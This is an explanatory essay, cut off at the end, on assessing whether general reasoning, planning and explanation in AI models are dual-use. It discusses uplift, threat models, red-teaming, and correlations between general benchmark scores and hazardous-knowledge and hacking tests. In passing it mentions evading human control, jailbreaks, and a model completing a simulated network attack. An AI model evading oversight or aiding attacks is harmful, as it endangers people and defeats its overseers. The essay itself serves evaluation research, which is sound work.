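# Assessing general reasoning, planning and explanation in AI systems as dual-use capabilities

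## Why general skills can be dual-use, and how the claim can be tested

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both legitimate and harmful ends. Governments have long applied the term to goods such as machine tools and industrial chemicals. In artificial intelligence, it now mostly refers to large general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the American standards agency, defines a dual-use foundation model as one that learns from broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful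 cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

Those examples are all harms, but the abilities a model would need for them are often not harmful in themselves. Anyone who helps with a long technical project has to work out what follows from the facts, put the steps in a workable order, and see why the last attempt failed. These skills are equally useful to an engineer, a student and an attacker. So an AI system that reasons, plans and explains well on unfamiliar problems might count as dual-use even if nobody trained it on anything dangerous.

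An assessor needs to state the claim that general skills are dual-use in a form that a test could prove wrong. If a skill is dual-use simply because an attacker could use it, then reading and arithmetic are dual-use too, and the label no longer distinguishes one skill from another. Dismissing the claim outright would also be too hasty, since a model with no special knowledge of a hazardous subject might still help an attacker who can look up the facts but cannot organise them.

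*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), an early attempt to separate dangerous capabilities from generally useful ones, ran into this difficulty. It lists nine dangerous capabilities for which developers should test their models. Most are plainly offensive, such as hacking, deception and acquiring weapons, but the list also includes long-horizon planning. This means making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and doing so in novel settings without much trial and error. The paper leaves out many "generically useful" capabilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while acknowledging that these could also matter. An attacker needs to read as well as plan, but one plausible reason for listing only planning is that it is scarcer: almost any attacker can read, but few can run a long project well. Testing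 a model alone could not establish this, because it depends on what attackers can already do.

### The terms

A general skill is an ability to reason, plan or explain that is not specific to one subject. Reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the facts support but do not state, as when a woman reads that the last bus leaves at ten and the film ends at half past ten, and concludes that she will need a taxi. Planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal under constraints, and revising them when something fails. A family moving house books the van for the one free Saturday, packs the kitchen last, and rearranges the day when the lift breaks down. A test that grades only a written plan will miss the ability to revise it. Explanation means conveying how something works, or why it failed, so that the recipient can act on it. A mechanic might explain a fault over the telephone by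 helping the caller find the loose cable. Reading out the correct page of the manual is not enough if the caller remains baffled, so part of the evidence for a good explanation is what the listener understands or can do afterwards.

Transfer is success on tasks that differ in kind from those developers used to train or test a model. A student who learned to trace faults in electrical circuits has transferred the skill if she can then trace a fault in a heating system without further lessons. If she solves the same circuit with different resistors, she has only repeated what she learned. Many cases fall between these two, and much of the argument about what a test score means is about how different two tasks must be before success on the second counts as transfer.

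A skill is dual-use when the same exercise of it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Finding a flaw in software helps both the owner who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to get in. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the underlying capability "value neutral" and attributes the risk to what an actor intends and does with it. The paper concludes that a measure of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk.

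Uplift is how much better or faster an actor does with the model than with the tools already available. If a novice needs six hours to repair a boiler with a search engine and four with a chatbot, the uplift is two hours. Organisations define the word differently, so published figures need to be read with care. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting definitions. The RAND Corporation counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the change from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human.

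*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative, while the word "uplift" presupposes an improvement. A study of uplift can still find no improvement.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. If a public library already holds the same instructions in a form people can follow, a chatbot that recites them adds little. The size of the addition depends on the baseline, and sources use different ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI, and its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), estimates that baseline before estimating uplift. The U.S. AI Safety Institute instead tells assessors to count attackers'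 existing tools, including AI models, as part of the baseline. If last year's free model does nearly as well as a new one, the new model might add a great deal of risk against the first baseline and almost none against the second. Neither baseline is wrong, but a figure for marginal risk means little without a stated baseline.

Elicitation is the effort made in a test, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability. A test with too little elicitation can underestimate what the model could do elsewhere. Even trivial-looking changes can matter. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) cites a finding that performance improved when researchers put "Take a deep breath" in front of the task. It uses the term "capability elicitation problem" for the difficulty of knowing, when a model fails, whether a better prompt, an extra tool or a second try would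 have worked. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators push performance as high as they can and allow for attackers who could put in more effort than they did.

A stand-in task is a harmless task chosen because it needs the same skills as a harmful one. For example, a bank can test whether its staff would fall for a fraudulent email by sending them a fake one that steals nothing. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a test may be a safe variant that demands the same capabilities as the misuse it represents, a single step of the harmful sequence, a task that draws on similar skills, or a task that experts are confident is easier. If a model fails at a necessary step, or at a task much easier than the real one, it probably cannot complete the whole harmful task, provided that the evaluators elicited its ability properly. Success at the easier task is much weaker evidence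 that the model can complete the harmful one.

### Four links in the claim

These terms let us split the claim "this general skill is dual-use" into four smaller claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Generality: the skill is general, and more than a collection of separate tricks for separate subjects.
2. Transfer: the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks.
3. Harmful tasks: the skill works on tasks that lead to harm.
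4. Uplift: the skill gives some actor something that the actor lacked.

If models that do well in logic also do well in planning, law and chemistry, a common ability may explain the scores. But the scores could also rise together without any shared skill, because newer models may be larger and trained on more material in every subject. Training experiments can better separate these explanations, because the researcher changes one thing, for example by training a model on puzzles, and measures which other scores change.

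Researchers can also study transfer through training experiments, tests on unfamiliar problems, and predictions of results made from a task's demands before running it. A persistent concern in testing transfer is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test problems or close copies of them, so the test measures memory instead of reasoning.

For harmful tasks, the evidence comes mostly from stand-in tasks, from long tasks that a model carries out on its own, and from attacks on simulated computer networks. In most domains nobody can responsibly test the harmful task itself, so evaluators nearly always have to infer the risk from a different test. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about another, even when the two look related, and that cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.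 A high score on reasoning puzzles therefore does not by itself show that a model could cause harm in a laboratory or on a corporate network.

Measuring uplift requires people, or at least data about people. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not, for instance in motivation, and researchers who simply compared the two groups would attribute the effects of those differences to the model. A benchmark cannot measure uplift because it scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions and involves no person whose performance could change.

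Trials can also mislead. Participants in the group without AI may break the rules and use it anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that they may also get AI help without seeking it, because search engines now build AI into their results. Both problems make the two groups more alike and the measured uplift smaller. A trial may also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is said to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists as one threat that AI raises scores through fluent or long-winded answers without improving the skill in question. Finally, a trial of one model with one group of people on one task is evidence about that combination, so results from students working for an afternoon may not apply to a criminal organisation with a year.

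Observed misuse is also evidence about the same link. It shows what attackers actually do, but most of them try to stay hidden.

A trial can show that a model helps people with a hazardous kind of work without showing whether its general skill is the reason. Suppose novices with a chatbot do far better than novices without one. The chatbot may have reasoned about their particular mistakes, or it may have supplied a fact that they would otherwise have spent a week looking for. If it supplied a fact, the model is still a concern, but removing that fact from the training data might remove most of the uplift. If its reasoning was responsible, removing facts would do much less. Anyone deciding what to do about the model therefore needs evidence of generality and transfer as well as evidence of uplift.

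### Threat models

Uplift means helping a particular actor towards a particular outcome. A threat model specifies the actor, the harmful outcome and the sequence of steps between them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the term "threat profile" for much the same thing and asks developers to include how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task in the sequence. The same capability can appear in several threat models and provide different uplift in each. For example, automated discovery of software flaws may help a criminal group more than a state, which may already employ people who do it well.

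*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explanatory series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the image of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how severe the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there. Almost every actor already has some rungs: a laboratory has equipment and trained staff, a state has money and authority, and a criminal group may have tools and contacts. AI can add more. The rungs CSIS lists include generating plans, troubleshooting failures and integrating tools, all of which are general skills.

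The image makes it plain why one model can pose very different risks in different hands. A model may explain uranium enrichment correctly to a person who has no centrifuges and no fissile material, and that person is then no nearer to a weapon in any sense that matters. For a state with a civilian nuclear industry, the same explanation might fill a gap between rungs that are already there. CSIS draws from this a list of what an evaluation should report:

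- the harmful outcome and its threshold;
- the actor, and what that actor already has;
- the bottleneck that the model weakens;
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise;
- the human work and physical constraints that remain;
- whether the same capability also helps the defence.

The last item is easy to forget, but it is nearly always relevant to general skills. For example, after an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

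In a real sequence of steps, the lack of one necessary resource can block everything, and no amount of good planning will replace it. The ladder image is misleading here if taken too far, because rungs look interchangeable, as though five new ones at the bottom could make up for one missing at the top.

Goldstein and Sastry, of Georgetown University and OpenAI, frame the assessment as a series of questions about a system X and a malicious use Y. The assessor must first choose Y, in what they call stage zero, by asking experts, studying past incidents, or going through existing lists of risks. This may well be the hardest stage for a general skill, because a good planner could plan an unlimited number of things, and assessors can't test for a risk that nobody has thought of.

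Under Plausibility, the assessor asks whether X can do Y at all, even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and try to make the system do Y. They may improve the prompts, add tools, or train the model further for the purpose; if it cannot do the task even after such training, it is unlikely to do so by default. Goldstein and Sastry accept success on tasks close to Y in place of a complete demonstration, and they suggest a safety margin for models that fall just short, since later improvements could enable them to succeed. Both allowances are reasonable precautions, but the first assumes that success on nearby tasks transfers to Y, and that assumption should be tested.

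In the Performance stage, the assessor asks how well X does Y: how reliably, cheaply and easily, and how much better than the alternatives. Evidence can come from benchmarks, experiments with people, and models of an attacker's costs. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the need for this stage with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and journalists, but nobody had compared the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show that the chatbot added anything. Later studies that did measure uplift had more mixed results.

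The remaining stage, observed use, is about whether people use X for Y in practice. The assessor looks at the application, the actor and the frequency, any of which may differ from what was expected. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide. In a hypothetical case involving a language model, terrorists who were expected to ask about chemistry might instead want help with planning, including timing, location and communication. An assessor who looks only for hazardous knowledge could miss this use of a general skill. Detected cases may also differ systematically from undetected ones, so more data of the same kind may not make the assessment more accurate.

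The framework covers harmful tasks and uplift fairly well but is of little help with generality, because it starts with a single malicious use, while the claim about general skill spans many. Goldstein and Sastry also say they mainly have human users in mind, not systems that act on their own.

### A chain of ten steps

Why should a modest improvement in a general skill worry anyone more than a large improvement in one hazardous speciality? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose that a project takes ten steps, that all of them are necessary, that each gets one try, and that the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on the chance of success at another. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then the product of the separate chances:

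P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

The figures below are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.8 | 11% |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 35% |
| One step certain, nine at 0.8 | 13% |
| One physical step at 0.05, nine at 0.8 | 0.7% |
| One physical step at 0.05, nine at 0.9 | 1.9% |

Suppose a project has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and an actor has a 0.8 chance at each. The project then succeeds only about 11% of the time. A model that helps a little with every step, raising each chance to 0.9, more than triples the chance of overall success, to about 35%, because each improvement multiplies it by 1.125 and ten such factors come to about 3.2. A model that makes one step certain multiplies the overall chance by only 1.25, to about 13%. A specialist tool would have to make six of the ten steps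 certain to beat the broad gain.

This is the best simple argument for taking general skills seriously, but it assumes that all the steps in the chain are alike. Suppose instead that one step is physical, such as obtaining a controlled material, and has a 0.05 chance of success whatever the model does. Raising the other nine steps from 0.8 to 0.9 still nearly triples the total chance of success, but only from 0.7% to 1.9%. Reporting the ratio would give a very different impression from reporting the difference, though both are correct. A narrow gain can also raise the total more than a broad one in such a chain. Help that raised the physical step alone from 0.05 to 0.2, with the others left at 0.8, would bring the total to 2.7%. Whether breadth or depth matters more therefore depends on where the actor's bottleneck is, so a test of general skill can't settle the question without a threat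 model that specifies the bottleneck.

The most harmful assumption is that the steps are independent. Steps in a real project tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same person's competence. In the extreme case, 80% of actors succeed at every step and the other 20% fail at every step. Each step still has an 80% success rate, but the whole project also succeeds 80% of the time, instead of the 11% that independence implies. Step-by-step averages alone are compatible with any total from zero to 80%. A better method is to estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded, since multiplying these conditional chances gives the exact total. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) does this for a six-part cyberattack scenario. For instance, experts judge the malware step on the condition that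 the deceptive email before it has already worked. Such estimates are harder to produce because tests usually measure tasks in isolation.

Retries matter nearly as much. If the actor may attempt each step twice, and the attempts are independent, a step at 0.8 becomes a step at 0.96 and the whole project goes from 11% to 66%. At 0.9 per attempt, it would reach 90%. The broad gain in skill from 0.8 to 0.9, which tripled the chance of success without retries, now raises it by little more than a third. But seeing why an attempt failed and trying something better is itself part of planning and explanation. Where a beginner would give up or repeat the same mistake, a model may make the second attempt worthwhile. A calculation with one try per step omits that contribution. Retrying can also be risky or difficult, since a failed intrusion may alert the defenders and a spoiled material may be hard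 to replace.

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks on a similar principle, in which an attacker must succeed at every included step. They acknowledge that this simplifies real attacks. A step can succeed in part, as when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make a later step harder. A tactic may recur within one attack, and it tends to get easier once it has worked. An attacker who fails on one route may also reach the same goal by another, but the models do not include multiple attack paths. Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success can therefore overestimate the attacker's chances when steps succeed only in part or leave traces, and it underestimates them when the attacker has other routes or gains experience. No single correction works for every attack.

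Their models treat the chance that an attack succeeds as one of four factors. The other three, which the ten-step calculation lacks, are the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, and the damage per successful attack. Murray and colleagues note that help with strategy and planning could raise the number of people capable of an attack, or the number of attacks they can complete in a year, and they suggest that future work look for benchmarks aimed more directly at such abilities. In their provisional results, no single factor accounts for most of the added risk. These results are weak evidence, because language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for eight of the nine scenarios, and Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even without these results, a low chance of success per attempt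 is reassuring only where attempts are few or expensive. In the chain with the physical bottleneck, if there are fifty independent attempts instead of one, the chance of at least one success rises from 29% to 62% when the other nine steps go from 0.8 to 0.9.

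## Correlations between general test scores and hazardous ones

Scores from ordinary tests are the easiest evidence to obtain on whether general skill carries over to hazardous tasks. Developers and independent testers have already run hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, most of them harmless and a few about weapons or hacking. The models that lead on the harmless tests mostly lead on the hazardous ones too, so an assessor could estimate some of the danger from ordinary scores. However, the correlation may be due as much to the models' size and age as to general skill.

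### One score from many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to account for it. Language models show the same pattern. The usual way to extract what their test scores have in common is principal component analysis. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, start with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. They rescale every column to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no test counts for more because its scores are more spread out. They then choose one weight per test to make the weighted total vary as much as possible across models. (The squares of the weights must sum to one, because otherwise the variation could be increased without limit by using larger weights.) This total is the first principal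 component, and each model's total is its general score.

If one component accounts for much of the variation in the table, researchers call it a general factor. How much it accounts for depends on the number of tests as well as on how well they agree. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, and r is not negative, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

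Five unrelated tests give a share of 20%, and five tests that correlate at 0.5 give 60%. Forty tests that correlate at 0.5 give only 51%, so a high share from a few tests partly reflects the small number of tests.

Published shares vary accordingly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that the first component explains 90% of the variance across five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, for the 19 models with complete scores. He puts the usual figure for human test batteries at 40–60%. Ren and colleagues find 71% across twelve tests and 26 chat models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half, using data from an index of 39 benchmarks but keeping only those created since 2023.

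None of these figures shows that models have a single general ability. Krakauer separates the statistical g, which summarizes a table of scores, from a psychological g, which would be a real capacity that causes the scores. The first can exist without the second. Suppose there are a hundred small tricks, each test draws on sixty of them, and each model has mastered only some. Any two tests must share at least twenty tricks, so their scores will tend to rise together even though no trick is general. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar argument against Spearman in 1916, and it applies at least as well to models trained on overlapping data from the internet.

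### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components need a full table, and real tables of model scores are mostly holes. Nobody runs the newest models on tests that became too easy years ago, and the oldest models never took the new ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who sat different papers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number, its capability, and each test two: a difficulty, and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that connects them:

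expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where capability equals difficulty.

The index can compare models that have no test in common, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. In an invented example, two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 1 and the hard one a difficulty of 3. A model with a capability of 2 is one unit above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so its expected scores are 73% and 27%. A second model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%, so its capability must be 3 and its expected score on the easy test is 88%. The example also shows why old tests stop being informative. Models with capabilities of 6 and 7 would score 99.3% and 99.8% on the easy test, a difference that a few badly worded questions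 could hide.

In the real data, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. Epoch AI records the model as scoring 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from the scores. The simpler version of the method finds the values that minimize the squared differences between expected and observed scores. For the main index, Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current fit. Epoch corrects for lucky guessing and for known errors in the tests. Where a model has several scores on a test from different settings, Epoch uses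 the highest, which suits risk assessors because they want to know what the model can do at its best.

### How well the tests agree

Epoch AI has also compared 17 benchmarks two at a time. It used rank correlation, which asks only whether two tests put the models in the same order: 1 means the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. The median was 0.73. Epoch sorted the tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. (Its methods note mentions 15 benchmarks and gives the last two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

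The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small, so a coding test predicts the order of models on a mathematics test nearly as well as another coding test would, as one would expect if some general ability affected both scores. However, Epoch required only five models in common to include a pair of tests. With five models, two unrelated tests would correlate at 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable, but the correlation for any single pair deserves little trust. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, but this is not independent confirmation because Epoch calculates the index from them.

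Epoch ran a principal component analysis on the index's data and found, besides the general factor, one more component that barely stood out from what random numbers would produce. It gives high weights to tests in which a model carries out multi-step work on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The author could not name this mixture until a colleague linked it to Claude. The models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic's Claude family and the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

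Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so a developer who raises it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Claudiness is evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch calls it weak, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The analysis also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the pattern in the scores look cleaner than it is.

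Later evidence is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general scores predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, and is within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Its closing doesn't favour either the deep or the contingent world, because the gap should never have opened in the deep world and could close in the contingent world as soon as Anthropic decided to spend money on mathematics.

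If the correlation is deep, a developer could not make a model better at engineering without also making it better at hacking. If it is contingent, a developer might be able to avoid funding a hazardous skill, and a general score would then overstate the danger. A general score could also understate the danger. Hacking has more in common with multi-step computer work than with competition mathematics, so a model that is relatively strong at computer work, as Claude is, may be better at hacking than its general score suggests.

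### Hazardous knowledge and hacking exercises

Ren and colleagues made the best-known comparison between general and hazardous scores in a 2024 critique of careless safety claims. They argued that scores on many "safety" benchmarks rise whenever a model gets more capable, so a company can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. To test this, they calculated a general score for each of 26 chat models and correlated it with the models' results on a range of safety benchmarks.

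The benchmarks Ren and colleagues used included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They wanted a higher score to mean a safer model on every benchmark, so they inverted the WMDP scores, giving models lower scores for more correct answers. The inverted scores correlated negatively with general capability, at −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. More capable models therefore tended to know more of the hazardous answers, and the two rankings matched closely. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

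That comparison slightly favours WMDP, because a general score averages out the noise in twelve tests and will correlate better with almost anything than a single test would. But the general score correlated only weakly with tests of social bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, so the result is not just an artefact of all tests correlating with each other. Hazardous knowledge rises with general capability as other knowledge does, but a model's willingness to misbehave has no simple relationship with capability.

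Ren and colleagues conclude that the "potential for weaponization increases significantly" as models become more capable. This is a stronger conclusion than a multiple-choice test can support. WMDP measures whether a model recognises a correct answer among several, not whether it can plan, diagnose a failed attempt or help a person. It therefore links general skill only to the knowledge used in harmful tasks, which a good library also provides. The general score is also biased towards knowledge, because it includes a medical licensing test and a broad exam of school and university subjects, so some of the correlation is between one test of biology and another.

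Hacking exercises are closer to real work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on challenges from Cybench in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report known as SafeWork-F1. The challenges are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had tools to act on their own inside a sealed computing environment. The researchers report "a strong correlation between general reasoning capabilities and offensive success".

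It is hard to know how strong this evidence is. In their summary of the exercises, Liu and colleagues do not give a correlation coefficient or name the measure of general reasoning. The February 2026 edition lists thirteen models, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the summary does not identify which of them took the exercises. Even a high coefficient from thirteen models would be imprecise. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.7 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues also describe the exercises as a way to quantify uplift, although the agents worked without people.

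Their account of the failures is more informative than the correlation. The models solved easy and middling challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long plans or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, and when something went wrong they could not find the fault or change course. If that description is right, the correlation came from short problems, and the general reasoning score did not capture the ability to revise a plan. Models have since improved at long tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. But a reasoning test that does not measure planning at one level of ability may well fail to measure it at other levels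 too.

Epoch has since built a more direct comparison. Its general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for a Cyber ECI it added 34 of them, refitted the whole statistical model, and then estimated each AI model's capability from the cyber tests alone, on a scale comparable with the general index. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on cyber tests as would be expected of a model five points better overall. This difference is the most useful thing a correlation study can give an assessor, because it shows where the general score would be misleading. Epoch applied a version of the method, with about fifteen benchmarks, to Claude Mythos Preview and judged the model a major advance in exploit development, which means building working attacks from known flaws. Epoch's documentation describes domain versions for mathematics, software engineering and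 cybersecurity, but none for biology or chemistry.

### Models from different years

In the invented table below, a general test and a hazardous test measure competing skills. Within every year, models that score higher on one test score lower on the other.

| Model | Year | General test | Hazardous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20% | 15% |
| B | 2022 | 25% | 12% |
| C | 2022 | 30% | 9% |
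| D | 2024 | 50% | 45% |
| E | 2024 | 55% | 42% |
| F | 2024 | 60% | 39% |
| G | 2026 | 80% | 75% |
| H | 2026 | 85% | 72% |
| I | 2026 | 90% | 69% |

Across all nine models the rank correlation is +0.80, close to the figures for WMDP. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.97. Within each year, however, the rank correlation is −1. Someone who used the general test to pick the least hazardous of the three 2026 models would choose G, which is the most hazardous. The overall correlation does not show this because nearly all of it comes from later models doing better on both tests.

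Real tables also include models of widely different ability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so two leading models released a year apart will usually differ by more than two rivals from the same month. Epoch warns that this affects its own correlations. The results for one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of the other benchmarks. In the WMDP comparison, the chat models varied widely in size, from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which has well over a hundred billion.

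Krakauer measured how much of the general factor remains after removing the effect of release date. He fitted a straight line through each of his five benchmarks' scores against release date and kept only the residuals, which show how far each model scored above or below what was normal for its date. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. All ten pairwise correlations between the residuals stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still held 77% of the variance, down from 90%. This is the best evidence for a strong general factor in language models, because it shows that differences in release date explain only part of the factor.

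Krakauer also argues that the factor is now breaking up. It accounted for 92% of the variance on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering first appeared. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm anything. The fall may also be due to noise, because by late 2024 the leading models were near the maximum score on several of these tests, and noise makes up more of the differences between scores when they bunch together.

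He also reports that once the general factor is removed, the tests fall into groups that trade off against each other, with hard mathematics and science on one side and simpler arithmetic and coding on the other. The average correlation among the remainders is −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a common factor, subtracting it forces the remainders to sum to roughly zero, and five such remainders of similar size must have an average correlation of about −0.25. Arithmetic alone therefore explains the negative average, though which tests group together may still be informative.

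*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford by Kearns (2025), identifies model size as another influence on scores, besides release date. Psychologists can look for hidden abilities in people without accounting for size, because humans have no equivalent of a parameter count. In language models, size predicts so much that a general factor extracted with the psychologists' method appears to be mostly a proxy for size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence scores, with some measurement error. Fitted to a large set of public results, it removed the dominant factor and described the data more economically than a standard factor model. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a method that measures ability by the principal components of benchmark scores.

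Ren and colleagues also correlated the WMDP scores with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into each model, and found correlations of −0.911 for biology, −0.830 for chemistry and −0.857 for cybersecurity. Compute alone correlated with the WMDP scores about as strongly as the general score did. Among the base models, which had no chat training, compute and general capability correlated at 0.965. If the same held for the chat models, the correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge at a fixed level of compute would be about zero for biology, 0.07 for chemistry and 0.24 for cybersecurity. This calculation is rough because it mixes two sets of models and relies on compute estimates for only 21 of the 26. It also doesn't show that general skill is irrelevant, because compute and general skill rise together so closely in these data that their effects are hard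 to separate.

Forecasters can rely on the correlation, whatever its cause, to predict whether next year's much larger models will know more hazardous biology, but not to predict whether a new way of teaching models to reason will make them more dangerous at the same size.

### What a hazardous score measures

A correlation also depends on whether the tests measure what their names suggest, which is called construct validity. Kearns lists familiar problems with benchmarks, including contamination, wrong answers in the marking key, and scores that shift when someone paraphrases a question or changes the names in it. Hazardous tests have the further problem that a model may fail to complete a harmful task either because it can't or because it refuses.

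*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models. One of the tests, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, and its main score does not distinguish refusal from incompetence. By that score, the safest of the 18 models in the main comparison was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and weakest. It may have refused often, but it may also have been unable to do the tasks, in which case a more skilled model that refused just as often would look more dangerous. An assessor who correlates general scores with a test of this kind is correlating them with a mix of skill and willingness, which may move the score in opposite directions.

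The choice of metric can also create or remove a correlation. In R-Judge, another of the tests, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each record is unsafe. Wang and colleagues compared the results with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was +0.76 for R-Judge's headline score, which rewards catching unsafe records, and +0.16 for the share of harmless records that the model correctly cleared. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models scored.

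Small samples also produced misleading correlations. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off among seven models. The better a model was at clearing harmless records, the more of AgentHarm's harmful tasks it completed, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between MMLU and cleared records fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

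The audit found no common factor among the four agent-safety tests. This does not contradict the general capability factor, because three of the tests mainly measure how an agent behaves when someone tries to misuse it. The finding does cast doubt on any claim that rests on a dozen models and an unstated metric, including, on present evidence, the strong correlation in SafeWork-F1. ADeLe, which rates how much of each ability a task demands, avoids part of the problem by specifying the abilities before anyone looks at the scores.

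### Order and distance

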